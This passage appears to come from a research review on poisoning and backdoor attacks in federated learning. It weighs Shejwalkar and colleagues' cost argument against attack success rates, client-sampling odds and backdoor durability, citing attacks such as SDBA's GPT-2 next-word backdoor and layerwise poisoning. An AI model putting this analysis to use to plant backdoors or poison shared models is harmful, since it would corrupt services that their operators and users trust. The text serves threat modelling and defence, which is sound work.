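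Shejwalkar and colleagues use the example of Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. Controlling 25% of them, as some attacks assume, would take 250 million phones and cost over $6 billion at their price of about $25 per device. Controlling even 0.01% would take 100,000 phones and cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then need engineers to keep up with changes in the app, and anyone with such resources could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. Fake clients would be cheaper, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service can keep them out.

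Untargeted attacks were tested with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. With 1% of clients malicious, models trained with robust aggregation rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings, and simple norm clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate rules.

Their claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is harder to accept. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping data. In the same paper, they call a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a commercial service.

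The objection also applies less directly to backdoors, which they didn't test and which can work without lowering ordinary accuracy. But a backdoor still has to remain after the server averages the clients' updates, and Zhuang and colleagues' layer attack failed when only 1% of clients were malicious.

The main reply comes from FedPerturb, which ruined an undefended ResNet18 with 2% of clients malicious. That share is still 200 times the proposed limit for large systems, but the result is more relevant to a group of 50 hospitals or banks, where one compromised member is 2% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards make an attack less likely but don't limit the damage if one happens.

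In large systems, a small share of malicious clients also means that attackers rarely take part in a round. This table gives the chance that a round includes at least one attacker, assuming the server samples clients at random from a very large pool.

| Malicious share | 10 clients per round | 100 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
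| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Sampling more clients makes an attacker's presence more likely, but each one then has a smaller share of the average.

Many simulations avoid this problem by placing an attacker in every round, including those by Zhuang and colleagues and the experiments on layer-wise limits. SDBA and Neurotoxin's next-word experiments do so for as long as the attack lasts. The main tests in *BackFed* use random sampling instead.

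When ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, including exactly one malicious client in every round gives the same average number as random sampling. But random sampling would include no malicious clients in 33% of rounds, exactly one in 41% and two or more in 26%. The forced schedule removes the rounds in which only honest clients take part and could repair the model, but it also prevents malicious clients from working together in the same round.

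The assumption matters much more in SDBA, where the server picks ten of 8,000 clients each round. An average of one attacker per round would require 800 compromised clients. A single compromised client would take part about once in 800 rounds, rather than in 100 consecutive rounds. Even with random sampling, the assumed share of malicious clients can be unrealistic. *BackFed* assumes that 10% of clients are malicious, which means more than 8,000 of the 83,293 clients in its Reddit task.

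Durability matters most to attackers who seldom take part in training, because the effect of each poisoned update must last until the next one. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round samples 50 clients, a malicious client would take part about once every 200 rounds. SDBA's backdoor in GPT-2 lasted longer than that, but only after 30 poisoned rounds in a row, so the result doesn't show whether a single update would have a lasting effect. *Persistent and Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Layerwise Model Poisoning* reports that poisoning specific layers lets even an attacker who takes part only briefly plant a lasting backdoor, in tests on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and Reddit comments. To answer Shejwalkar and colleagues, such an attack would have to work with one or two poisoned updates among thousands of honest clients.
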